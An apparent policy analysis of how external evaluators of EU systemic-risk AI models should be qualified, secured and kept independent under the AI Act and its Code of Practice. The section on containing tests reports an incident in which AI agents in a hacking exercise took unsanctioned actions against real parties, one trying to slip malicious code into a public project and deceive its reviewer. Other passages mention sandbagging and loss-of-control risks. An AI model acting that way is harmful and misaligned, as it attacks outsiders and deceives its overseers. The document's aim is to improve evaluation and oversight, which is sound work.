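# Qualification and independence criteria for external evaluators of EU systemic-risk AI models

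## Where external evaluators fit in the EU rules

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model (the kind behind chatbots and AI agents) on the EU market, and heavier duties on the few companies whose models are the most capable. Most of those few have signed a voluntary code of practice, in which they agreed that "adequately qualified" and "independent external" testers would check these models for large-scale dangers. Each company picks its own testers, so the meaning of those two phrases matters a good deal.

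### Systemic-risk models

The heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through what others build on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of one provision of the Act, gives the full definition.

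Capabilities are hard to measure while a model is still in training, so the Act also uses the amount of training computation as a proxy. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and it is up to the company to argue otherwise.

The compute threshold is becoming outdated as a proxy for systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints above the official text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the European Commission to raise it or consider thresholds based on capability. The number of models above the threshold affects how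 much outside testing is needed, because every signatory model above it needs an external evaluator unless an exemption applies.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, condenses Article 55 of the Act into four duties. The provider of a systemic-risk model, meaning the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, must:

- evaluate the model in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
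- assess and mitigate those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- keep the model secure, both digitally and physically.

The Act contains little detail on how to carry out any of the four. Supplying that detail is the main job of the code.

### The Code and its signatories

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, over several rounds of comment from providers and civil society. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Providers may use other means, but they must comply with the Act either way.

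*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Not every signatory must arrange outside testing, because the safety chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model. According to the Commission, most companies that do have such a model are signatories.

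Providers that sign the Code have an easier relationship with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), enforcement towards signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which seems to overstate it, since the Commission says that providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite them to sign again when the text changes.

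### The duty in Appendix 3.5

Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These supplement the evaluations by signatories' own staff and cannot replace them. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Methods include sets of questions, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

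The duty runs risk by risk. Providers of systemic-risk models that follow the Code always have to examine at least four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

An evaluator who is excellent on one of these may be of little use on another, so a single release can need several evaluators. The duty applies to the full risk assessment, which a provider completes before a model reaches the market and repeats when something undermines the original case for the model's safety. It does not apply to lighter automated checks during development.

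It is disputed whether the Act itself requires external testing or only the Code does. None of the four duties in CSET's list mentions external evaluators, but the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) traces their involvement to Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

A signatory may go without an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. Under Appendix 2, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and no known difference between the two models may indicate a material increase in risk. The provider must also have real insight into the reference model. The Code treats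 this condition as met if the provider built the model itself or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A company that trails the frontier therefore cannot simply use a rival's stronger closed model as its reference.

Appendix 2 does not require that an external evaluator ever tested the reference model. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve, and so can a later one that went through the full process without an external evaluator, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The oldest reference models are probably useless for a frontier release in late 2026, because the new model will score higher. The exemption should mostly help minor variants and smaller models.

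A failed search also releases the signatory from the duty. It must have looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still appoints nobody adequately qualified, it may proceed, but it must count the lack of external evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A lax reading of "qualified" therefore lets a provider discharge the duty with a weak evaluator, while a strict reading lets it more easily report that no suitable evaluator exists.

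The provider has to explain its decision about using an external evaluator in the Model Report, the safety file it sends to the AI Office around the time of release. If it used one, it attaches any available report from that evaluator and uses the qualification criteria to explain its choice. If it used none, it has to justify the exemption.

### Four outsiders with similar names

External evaluators are easy to confuse with three other kinds of outside assessor.

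| Outsider | Who chooses them | What they do | Who receives the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluator (Appendix 3.5 of the Code) | The provider | Tests the model for a systemic risk | The provider; available reports also go to the AI Office |
| Commission-appointed expert (Article 92 of the Act) | The Commission | Evaluates the model on the Commission's behalf | The Commission |
| Scientific panel member (Article 68 of the Act) | The Commission | Advises on models, risks and methods; raises alerts | The AI Office and national authorities |
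| Outside security reviewer (Appendix 4.5 of the Code) | The provider | Checks the defences against theft and misuse of the model | The provider; available reports also go to the AI Office |

Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The provider must then give them access to the model, including its source code if necessary, and risks a fine if it refuses. The procedure for selecting experts has been in force since 10 August 2026 and appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

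The scientific panel is a standing advisory body of 60 experts. According to the European Commission, they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia. A formal alert from the panel can prompt an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission may appoint panel members to carry out these evaluations, but membership alone does not give them a model to test.

Security reviewers assess whether a thief, an insider or the model itself could get past the company's defences and extract the model's parameters. They do not evaluate the model's abilities. Appendix 4.5 provides for such reviews where a signatory's in-house expertise is inadequate. The reviewer must be "independent external" in the same sense as the evaluator, because the Code defines the phrase only once, but the qualification conditions in Appendix 3.5 do not apply to security reviews.

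Measure 3.5 of the Code is easy to confuse with Appendix 3.5, a separate provision, because both concern "independent external evaluators". Under Measure 3.5, these are researchers who apply to the provider for free access to a model that is already on the market. The provider selects them by criteria that it publishes, and their work feeds into monitoring after release.

### Enforcement so far

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

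The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. In extreme cases, these include pulling a model from the market, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the largest signatories, 3% of turnover is the higher amount.

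The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30. Many of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions. Among other things, the Commission asked how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.

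In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The AI Office still prefers to use technical dialogue with providers first, and a Commission official told Soares that its AI safety team had 38 staff in July. Because the Code is voluntary, any fine would be for breaching the Act. But when the Commission deals with a signatory, it first looks at whether the signatory adheres to the Code, and a badly chosen evaluator would be visible there.

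### Qualified, and separately independent

Adequate qualification under Appendix 3.5 has three conditions. The evaluator must have:

1. significant expertise in the risk at issue, together with technical skill and experience in model evaluation;
2. appropriate information security protocols, internal and external;
3. an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the work requires access to any.

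Independence is a separate condition from qualification and security, because a well-qualified evaluator with secure systems may still rely on the provider for its income. The Code's definition of "independent external" excludes financial, operational and management dependence on the provider, as well as provider control over the evaluator's conclusions.

All of this wording needs interpretation before anyone can apply it to a real organisation. Someone has to decide how much experience is "significant" in a field only a few years old, and how secure a small evaluator must be before it handles an unreleased model. They also have to decide whether a fee from the provider amounts to financial dependence, and whether it matters that the provider chose the evaluator. The provider makes these judgements first, when it appoints an evaluator. The AI Office, which is working on a system for scoring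 evaluators, can then disagree.

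## What counts as enough expertise

To meet the first condition of Appendix 3.5, an evaluator must both have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". The Code's glossary defines neither requirement, and the condition doesn't specify a number of years or degrees for "significant" expertise.

### Why one half is not enough

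Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to produce results that are accurate in the test setting, hold up outside it, and are reproducible. Evaluators must also elicit the model's abilities by adjusting prompts, tools and settings, and sometimes training the model further, until it performs about as well as it can. At a minimum, they must get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker would. They must also limit the chance of sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms during the test.

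Most of this expertise is engineering skill. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The model refuses half of the questions, and the evaluator carelessly counts the refusals as wrong answers. The resulting low score mostly reflects the model's safeguards, which an attacker may be able to get around, but the provider could easily take it as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge.

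An evaluation team also needs domain expertise to avoid testing the wrong thing. For biological risks, someone has to know which steps in growing a virus novices fail at, and whether a well-written laboratory protocol would work. An engineer without that knowledge can run a flawless test of textbook facts and learn very little about the risk.

The expertise also has to match the systemic risk at issue, which is hard to apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Appendix 1.4 treats these as one systemic risk, but few people know more than one or two of the four fields. Read literally, Appendix 3.5 would require significant expertise in all of them. Providers must write scenarios for each systemic risk, and it seems more sensible to require expertise only in the scenarios that the evaluator will test. A provider that hires only biologists would then still lack an external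 evaluation of its nuclear scenarios. The Code does not settle the point, though one of its recitals says that every measure should be read in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

### The qualifications in Appendix 3.4

Appendix 3.4 gives more detail on expertise. Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, and the text, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, lists three "indicative qualifications" for either kind:

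1. a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
2. having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
3. three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is nascent, equivalent experience from study or from a field with directly transferable knowledge.

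It is unclear whether this list applies to external evaluators. They must conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes Appendix 3.4. Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that conduct the evaluations, without limiting these to the provider's employees. It also says that a signatory that engages external evaluators may rely on those evaluators' assurances that their staffing is adequate.

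The text also contains evidence against this reading. Appendix 3.5 has its own list of requirements for adequate qualification and refers to Appendix 3.4 only for access, information, time and other resources. Measure 7.3, on the contents of the Model Report, pairs internal teams with Appendix 3.4 and external evaluators with Appendix 3.5, which suggests that each appendix applies to a different group.

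The first reading is probably better, though the choice between them matters less than it may seem. An indicative qualification is evidence of expertise, so an evaluator could qualify with none of the three or fail despite having one. In practice, the list matters most when the provider has to explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report. A provider that chooses an evaluator with none of the listed qualifications will need to justify that choice well.

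The passage on staffing assurances seems to concern only whether the evaluator has enough people, because it appears among the resources a team needs, next to computing and engineering budgets. A provider should still check for itself whether those people know the field.

External evaluators must meet a higher standard of expertise than internal teams. Appendix 3.4 requires "relevant domain knowledge" and technical expertise, which a new in-house team might have before it has tested a model. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to have "significant" domain expertise and prior experience conducting evaluations.

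### From requirement to indication

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set stricter qualifications for external evaluators than the final Code, published four months later. The independent chairs wrote the draft in March 2025.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the qualifications | Mandatory for evaluation teams | Indicative |
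| Who needs one | Several members of each team | No number given |
| Work experience | At least three years of applied work in a directly relevant field | Three years, or equivalent experience if the field is nascent |
| Link to external evaluators | Explicit: the measure covers internal and external teams | Indirect: external evaluators work "pursuant to this Appendix 3" |
| Alternative route | Recognition by the AI Office | None |
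| Model Report | Qualifications of internal and external teams | No such item, but the provider explains its choice of external evaluator |

Even the draft's wording left some doubt about whether the credentials applied to external assessors. It required them to show domain expertise and evaluation skill "if relevant, as per criteria in Measure II.4.11", the measure that set out the credentials. But the chairs said in their notes that the credentials were meant for external assessors as well.

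The final text no longer sets a minimum number of qualified people, which may matter more than the word "indicative". A team can now claim biological expertise with only one biologist and nobody else able to notice her mistakes, which the draft would have made difficult.

An earlier draft would have let a provider choose an evaluator recognised by the AI Office without justifying the choice. Under the final text, the provider has to justify each choice, although the AI Office's planned scoring of evaluators may restore some of the certainty that recognition would have given.

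### The dispute over credentials

Some of these changes resemble what industry had asked for. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned five-page paper, called for removing prescriptive qualifications for internal teams and loosening the framing for external evaluators. According to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (Lobbyregister, 2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, sent the paper to the federal economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

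Microsoft's main objection was that credentials such as a PhD reflect one type of assessor, and that no standard or evidence connects them to good evaluations. Setting norms before such evidence exists could exclude capable people with other backgrounds. The paper added that it is hard to say whose credentials count in large companies, where a research team may devise an evaluation and a security or engineering team may run it.

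The objection overstates what the draft required. A PhD was only one way to show research experience, and a person with three years of applied work in the field needed no degree. Microsoft's point about missing evidence is stronger, because the chairs cited no research showing that people with these credentials run better evaluations.

The case for credentials rests largely on complaints about the second draft. According to the chairs' notes in the European Commission draft, many stakeholders said the second draft gave too little detail on relevant expertise. The chairs responded with criteria they hoped would suit signatories of every size without hurting research teams already performing well. They had also set themselves a general rule that measures should be specific and hard to circumvent.

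However, the same rule discouraged unnecessary proxies, and a PhD is a proxy. The chairs had just deleted a metric based on engineering hours from a neighbouring measure on elicitation, partly because hours alone would not have been sufficient. Three years in a job might also be insufficient on their own.

Still, some outward marks of expertise seem necessary, because the provider chooses its own evaluator. If nothing is attached to the word "significant", it will mean whatever the provider needs it to mean. An official can check a CV in an afternoon, whereas judging the quality of somebody's past evaluations takes an expert and a good deal more time. Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome: looser criteria give providers more discretion, and the same paper argued that external assessment should be optional. (The interest does not run entirely one way, since strict criteria also make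 it easier to report a failed search.)

The final text is a reasonable compromise if the AI Office asks evaluators for examples of their work instead of relying on their credentials. Providers should do the same before hiring an evaluator.

### What competent testing looks like

Some official guidance now describes what good work involves for the evaluation half of the condition. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. It completed the document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

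The guidance contains no credentials. It sets out what an evaluator should do, including:

- define in advance what the test measures, and justify why the chosen questions measure it;
- keep the questions used for adjusting prompts separate from those that produce the final score;
- check any automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample;
- read transcripts, especially of failed runs, for refusals, misunderstood instructions and cheating;
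- keep full logs, along with the model version and every relevant setting.

Under the guidance's rule of thumb, an evaluator should explore with perhaps two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the set, and hold back 20–30% for the final run. If it tunes its prompts on questions used for the reported results, the score will partly measure how well the prompts fit those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

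A provider can base its interview of a candidate on these practices. It can ask for the logs of an earlier evaluation, how the candidate split the questions, and an example of a bug the candidate found by reading transcripts. This is probably a better test than asking for diplomas, because people who have done the work will usually have answers.

But the guidance covers only part of what a systemic-risk evaluation needs. It deals with existing tests that software can grade, mostly question sets, and leaves out how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes:

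- red-teaming;
- tests of AI agents, which use tools over many steps;
- tests of a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave;
- assessments that need a specialist to judge the model's work;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

Those exclusions cover much of the most informative evidence on all four specified risks. For instance, an evaluator of cyber-attack risk will usually want to watch the model work as an agent against a realistic computer network. The guidance is therefore a minimum standard for technical skill. Evaluators that ignore it probably fail the condition, though following it shows only that they can run the simpler tests. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

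### Hard cases

A virologist with twenty years in the laboratory who has never tested a model would not meet Appendix 3.5 on her own. Her doctorate, publications and work experience satisfy two of the three indicative qualifications, but she has no experience of conducting evaluations. She would probably not know how to get past a model's refusal, or how much its answers depend on the wording of her questions.

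A virologist who lacks engineering expertise could join a team that has it, since an external evaluator can be an organisation whose members have different expertise. It is less clear whether a provider could hire the virologist and an engineering firm under separate contracts and count their qualifications together. There seems little reason to object if they design the tests and interpret the results together. But if the virologist delivers an opinion and the firm separately delivers a score, neither has conducted an evaluation with both kinds of expertise.

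A team of strong machine-learning engineers without a biologist is easily mistaken for a qualified one, because its work will look professional. The engineers can take a published biology benchmark, elicit the model well and report proper error bars, but they cannot tell how relevant the benchmark still is to building a weapon. Even with automated grading, the team needs someone who knows biology to check the grader against their own judgement. The biologist should help choose the tasks, grade a sample of the answers and have a say in the conclusions, rather than only skim the final report as an outside adviser.

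A newly founded organisation can qualify through the experience of its staff. All three indicative qualifications describe what people have done, and Appendix 3.5 does not require the organisation to have existed for a minimum period. Four people who ran biological evaluations at a government institute can leave and found a company that qualifies immediately. A large consultancy's reputation, however, does not help if the firm assigns two junior analysts who have never worked on the risk. The provider should therefore assess the people who will do the testing, and reassess if they change.

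Expertise gained through confidential work is hard to prove to a provider and then to the AI Office. Some of the people who know most about nuclear weapons or offensive hacking have published nothing, and some evaluators have done their best work under agreements that forbid them to discuss it. They can still meet the indicative qualifications, because only the one on evaluation methods depends on publication. Equivalent research experience counts, and so do three years of relevant work. Under the third draft, external assessors could have sent information about their qualifications directly to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 of the final text keeps a direct channel, but only for information about the access and resources they received. An evaluator could presumably still offer the AI Office details in confidence. Failing that, a provider could set a trial task and judge the result, which would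 also address Microsoft's concern about unusual backgrounds.

Loss of control is hard for a different reason, which is that hardly anyone has a long record in it and there is no established profession to recruit from. The Code describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The clause on nascent fields helps here because it lets study or work in a neighbouring field replace the three years. A researcher who has studied how models deceive their overseers easily qualifies. A security engineer who has spent years keeping hostile software inside a sealed environment might also qualify.

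The clause could also let in nearly everyone who works on AI, because loss of control is a risk about AI models, so the two halves of the condition overlap. The halves are still distinct, because an engineer who has run hundreds of coding benchmarks knows how to conduct evaluations but may never have had to check whether a model was underperforming on purpose. The words "directly transferable" should exclude her unless she shows she knows how to test for deliberate underperformance.

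### One team, four risks

A hypothetical team of three illustrates the condition. The first is a microbiologist with a PhD who has spent two years writing and grading biology tests for language models. The second is a machine-learning engineer with five years of experience who co-developed a widely used test for sandbagging. The third has worked for eight years as a penetration tester, breaking into clients' networks with their permission, and last year ran hacking tests on several AI agents.

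| Specified risk | Domain expertise | Evaluation experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biology only | Microbiologist and engineer | Qualified for biological scenarios |
| Loss of control | Engineer; some from the penetration tester | Engineer | Qualified |
| Cyber offence | Penetration tester | Penetration tester and engineer | Qualified |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Engineer, for the technical side | Not qualified |

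Cyber offence is the easy case. For weapons, a provider that listed the team as its evaluator for the whole category would be reading the text too broadly. It would do better to engage a chemist and a nuclear specialist for the remaining scenarios.

The loss-of-control rating is more debatable because it depends mainly on the engineer. Under the third draft, several members would have needed a relevant qualification. The penetration tester might have counted alongside the engineer, since a model that escapes human control may have to get through the same defences as an intruder. Under the final text, the engineer's record is probably enough, but a cautious provider would want a second person who could challenge his results.

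The team falls short on manipulation. The Code's description of this risk emphasises multi-turn conversations and targets who do not realise they are being influenced. The engineer could script such conversations and score how persuasive the model's messages look, but nobody on the team knows how to measure whether real people changed their beliefs, or for how long. A psychologist who had run persuasion experiments would close this gap. She would not need experience testing models if she and the engineer designed the study together.

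## Information security and confidentiality

Besides expertise, Appendix 3.5 requires "appropriate internal and external information security protocols" and, where needed, a confidentiality agreement, because even a skilled evaluator can lose or leak what the provider shares with it.

The Code names no security standard for evaluators and does not explain what makes a protocol "internal" or "external". Presumably internal protocols cover the evaluator's own staff, devices and records, and external ones cover its exchanges with the provider, subcontractors and anyone who receives results. The word "appropriate" is a little more definite, since Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that under the Code it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They apply the word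 to model access, but it also applies to security, so an evaluator that falls below the field's best practice probably fails the condition.

The AI Office could fill the gap when it scores evaluators. The European Commission's summary of the scoring proposal, however, mentions only expertise, evaluation skills and independence. (The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) left requirements for Commission-appointed experts out of that discussion.)

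### What an evaluator could lose

The most valuable item is the unreleased model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Someone who steals them can run the model anywhere and remove its safeguards with further training, and the provider cannot take the copy back.

Some evaluators also get a version of the model with few safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses. Someone could misuse this version without stealing its weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator, or anyone who obtained the evaluator's password, could ask it for help with a cyberattack.

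Testing creates dangerous material. The full logs of a biological or cyber evaluation may contain correct answers to harmful questions and the prompts that got past the safeguards. These logs are often stored on the evaluator's own systems.

Evaluators can also learn trade secrets, such as training data and architecture, sometimes without the provider disclosing them. Log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next words, can be enough to work out details of its size and architecture. Evaluators that work for several providers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A confidentiality agreement can forbid this, but nobody can check what a person remembers, so separate teams for rival clients are a better safeguard where the evaluator is large enough.

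### What each kind of evidence proves

The obvious ways for an external evaluator to demonstrate its information security are ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a SOC 2 report, though both are general-purpose and were not designed for testing AI models. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify organisations against it. A SOC 2 report presents an accountant's examination of a service company's controls, using criteria from the American accountancy profession.

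| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The organisation has a working system for finding and managing security risks | Whether the certificate covers the systems used for testing, and whether the controls are strong enough for an unreleased model |
| SOC 2 report, Type I | The controls were suitably designed on a given date | Whether staff follow them |
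| SOC 2 report, Type II | The controls worked over a period, usually of several months | Anything outside the chosen systems and period |
| Background check | The check found nothing disqualifying in a person's history | What the person will do next, and whether they handle data carefully |
| Work on the provider's premises | Sensitive material stays on the provider's systems | The evaluator's own security, and whether the provider is watching the tests |

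A provider should read the scope of a certificate before relying on it. A firm can certify its office network and leave out the cloud account where it runs AI agents. The Type II report is usually the most informative document because the auditor describes the tests and lists the exceptions.

Background checks are the only item in the table that the Code ties to external evaluators. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reprints, the duty to give evaluators adequate access is "without prejudice to" Appendix 4.4, point (1). Under that point, signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. The checks would not normally cover an evaluator who only sends questions through an interface.

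The Code does not define what counts as failing a check. A provider could reject a known critic on vague grounds, or start the checks so late that they shorten the testing period. The Code states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing in most cases. Providers would avoid most of this problem if they started the checks while searching for evaluators and gave written reasons for any rejection.

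### Interface access and model weights

Suppose two evaluators test the same unreleased model. The first sends questions through an interface while the model stays on the provider's servers. The second receives a copy of the weights and runs the model on its own machines.

If an intruder gets into the first evaluator's account, the provider can revoke the login to end the intruder's access to the model. The evaluator mainly has to protect its credentials and transcripts. Accounts assigned to named users, multi-factor login, encrypted storage and a date for deleting the logs would provide most of that protection, and a small team can manage all four.

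An evaluator that holds a copy of the model's weights needs roughly the protection that Appendix 4.2 requires of the provider, because the loss may be permanent if an intruder gets into its machines. This means encryption in transit and in storage, decryption only into temporary memory, and strict limits on physical access to the hardware. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate alone would be far too little. Appendix 4.2 also calls for a register of every device and location that stores the weights. It makes no exception for an evaluator's devices, so the provider remains responsible for the copy it has lent.

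Security requirements should rise with an evaluator's level of access. A single strict standard would be simpler to enforce, but a group that runs question sets would have to pay to protect model weights it never holds. Appendix 3.4 of the Code is consistent with a tiered approach, since it tells signatories to consider the security risks of "heightened" access and take appropriate measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, similarly wants assessors to demonstrate that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. It also asks for sufficient security guarantees, particularly where the model has fewer safeguards than the release version.

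However, access to the model's internals only partly measures the danger. If the first evaluator receives a helpful-only version, its password becomes much more valuable. Connecting that version to software tools and the internet requires still stronger controls, even though the evaluator still cannot see the model's weights.

Evaluators often don't need to hold a copy of a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which evaluators examine some of a model's internals through a controlled interface. Some tools for more private forms of access are still slow and awkward to use, so structured access won't suit every test. A provider that wants deep testing should still try it before sending anyone the weights.

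### Containing the test

An evaluator also has to stop the model from doing harm outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, failed to do so in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise that tested seven models on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

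In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

This safety failure seems relevant to "information security protocols", even though nobody stole a model or leaked a secret. Appendix 4.4 treats models as possible insider threats and includes sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, among the defences. That provision is mainly about protecting the weights, but extending it to protect outsiders' systems seems reasonable given the Code's overall aim. Otherwise, an evaluator could meet the security condition even if its tests attacked those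 systems.

A sandbox alone would not have been enough. The agents never broke out of AISI's, because they already had the internet. Judging from AISI's account, an evaluator that tests agents should:

- allow internet access only where the test needs it, and restrict it to what the test needs;
- monitor runs as they happen, with the ability to block actions or stop the run;
- check that the task can be solved by the intended route (a faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to believe that it could not);
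- limit in advance what a misbehaving model could reach, and revisit those limits as models improve;
- tell the provider and any affected outsiders when something goes wrong.

According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test designs. The post describes the incident as one of several across the sector. AISI's settings had been common practice, so private evaluators have little reason to think their tests were safer.

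The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has published official guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on cyber tests in which safeguards are reduced or turned off. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, issuing credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is not binding in the EU, but a provider could ask a candidate evaluator to demonstrate a shutdown, and would probably learn more about containment from that than from a certificate.

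Containment can make an evaluation less accurate. Real attackers have internet access, and an agent that cannot download an ordinary tool may look weaker than it is. An evaluator can reduce this problem by supplying approved tools inside the test environment, and should report any remaining differences from real-world conditions.

### Who may read the test runs

Signatories also have security duties towards the evaluator. Under Appendix 3.5, they may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs or outputs of test runs without the evaluator's express permission.

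The rule keeps test content from the provider so that the results stay valid. If a provider could read an evaluator's 300 biology questions, it could train the model to refuse those questions and little else, and the next version would look safer than it was. It could also anticipate bad results and dispute them before the evaluator had finished. The Commission's March 2026 draft procedure for its own evaluations included a similar protection, under which the Commission could require a provider to switch off logging that might track the tests. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supported this power because a provider could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour.

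The rule is hard to reconcile with the provider's own security work. A provider will want to know whether someone is misusing a helpful-only model, but even an automated filter that scans prompts is "analysing" them on a literal reading. Records of who logged in, when, and how much they used the model are easier to justify because they need not contain inputs or outputs. If the provider also wants to scan content, the evaluator could permit an automated scan for specified dangers, provided that the content is deleted promptly and the staff who train the model cannot access it.

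The evaluator's permission means less if the provider writes it into a standard contract and refuses access to anyone who strikes it out. The AI Office could ask to see the clause. If the evaluator withholds permission, it may be the only party able to see what an agent is doing during a run. The evaluator is then responsible for live monitoring, and one that cannot do this should not run high-risk agent tests under those terms.

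### When secrecy becomes a veto

The confidentiality condition applies only if the evaluator needs commercially confidential information, and it covers only that information. Providers may be tempted to ask for much broader confidentiality commitments.

A confidentiality agreement can protect a provider's secrets without giving the provider a veto over what the evaluator shares. For example, it could bar the evaluator from disclosing the model's architecture, training data or release date, and give the provider ten working days to check a draft report for those items. But if the agreement makes every result confidential and lets the evaluator share only what the provider approves in writing, the provider has a veto. This can affect the report even if the provider never uses it, because the evaluator will write with approval in mind. An evaluator that signed such an agreement would meet the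 confidentiality condition but would have trouble qualifying as independent under the Code.

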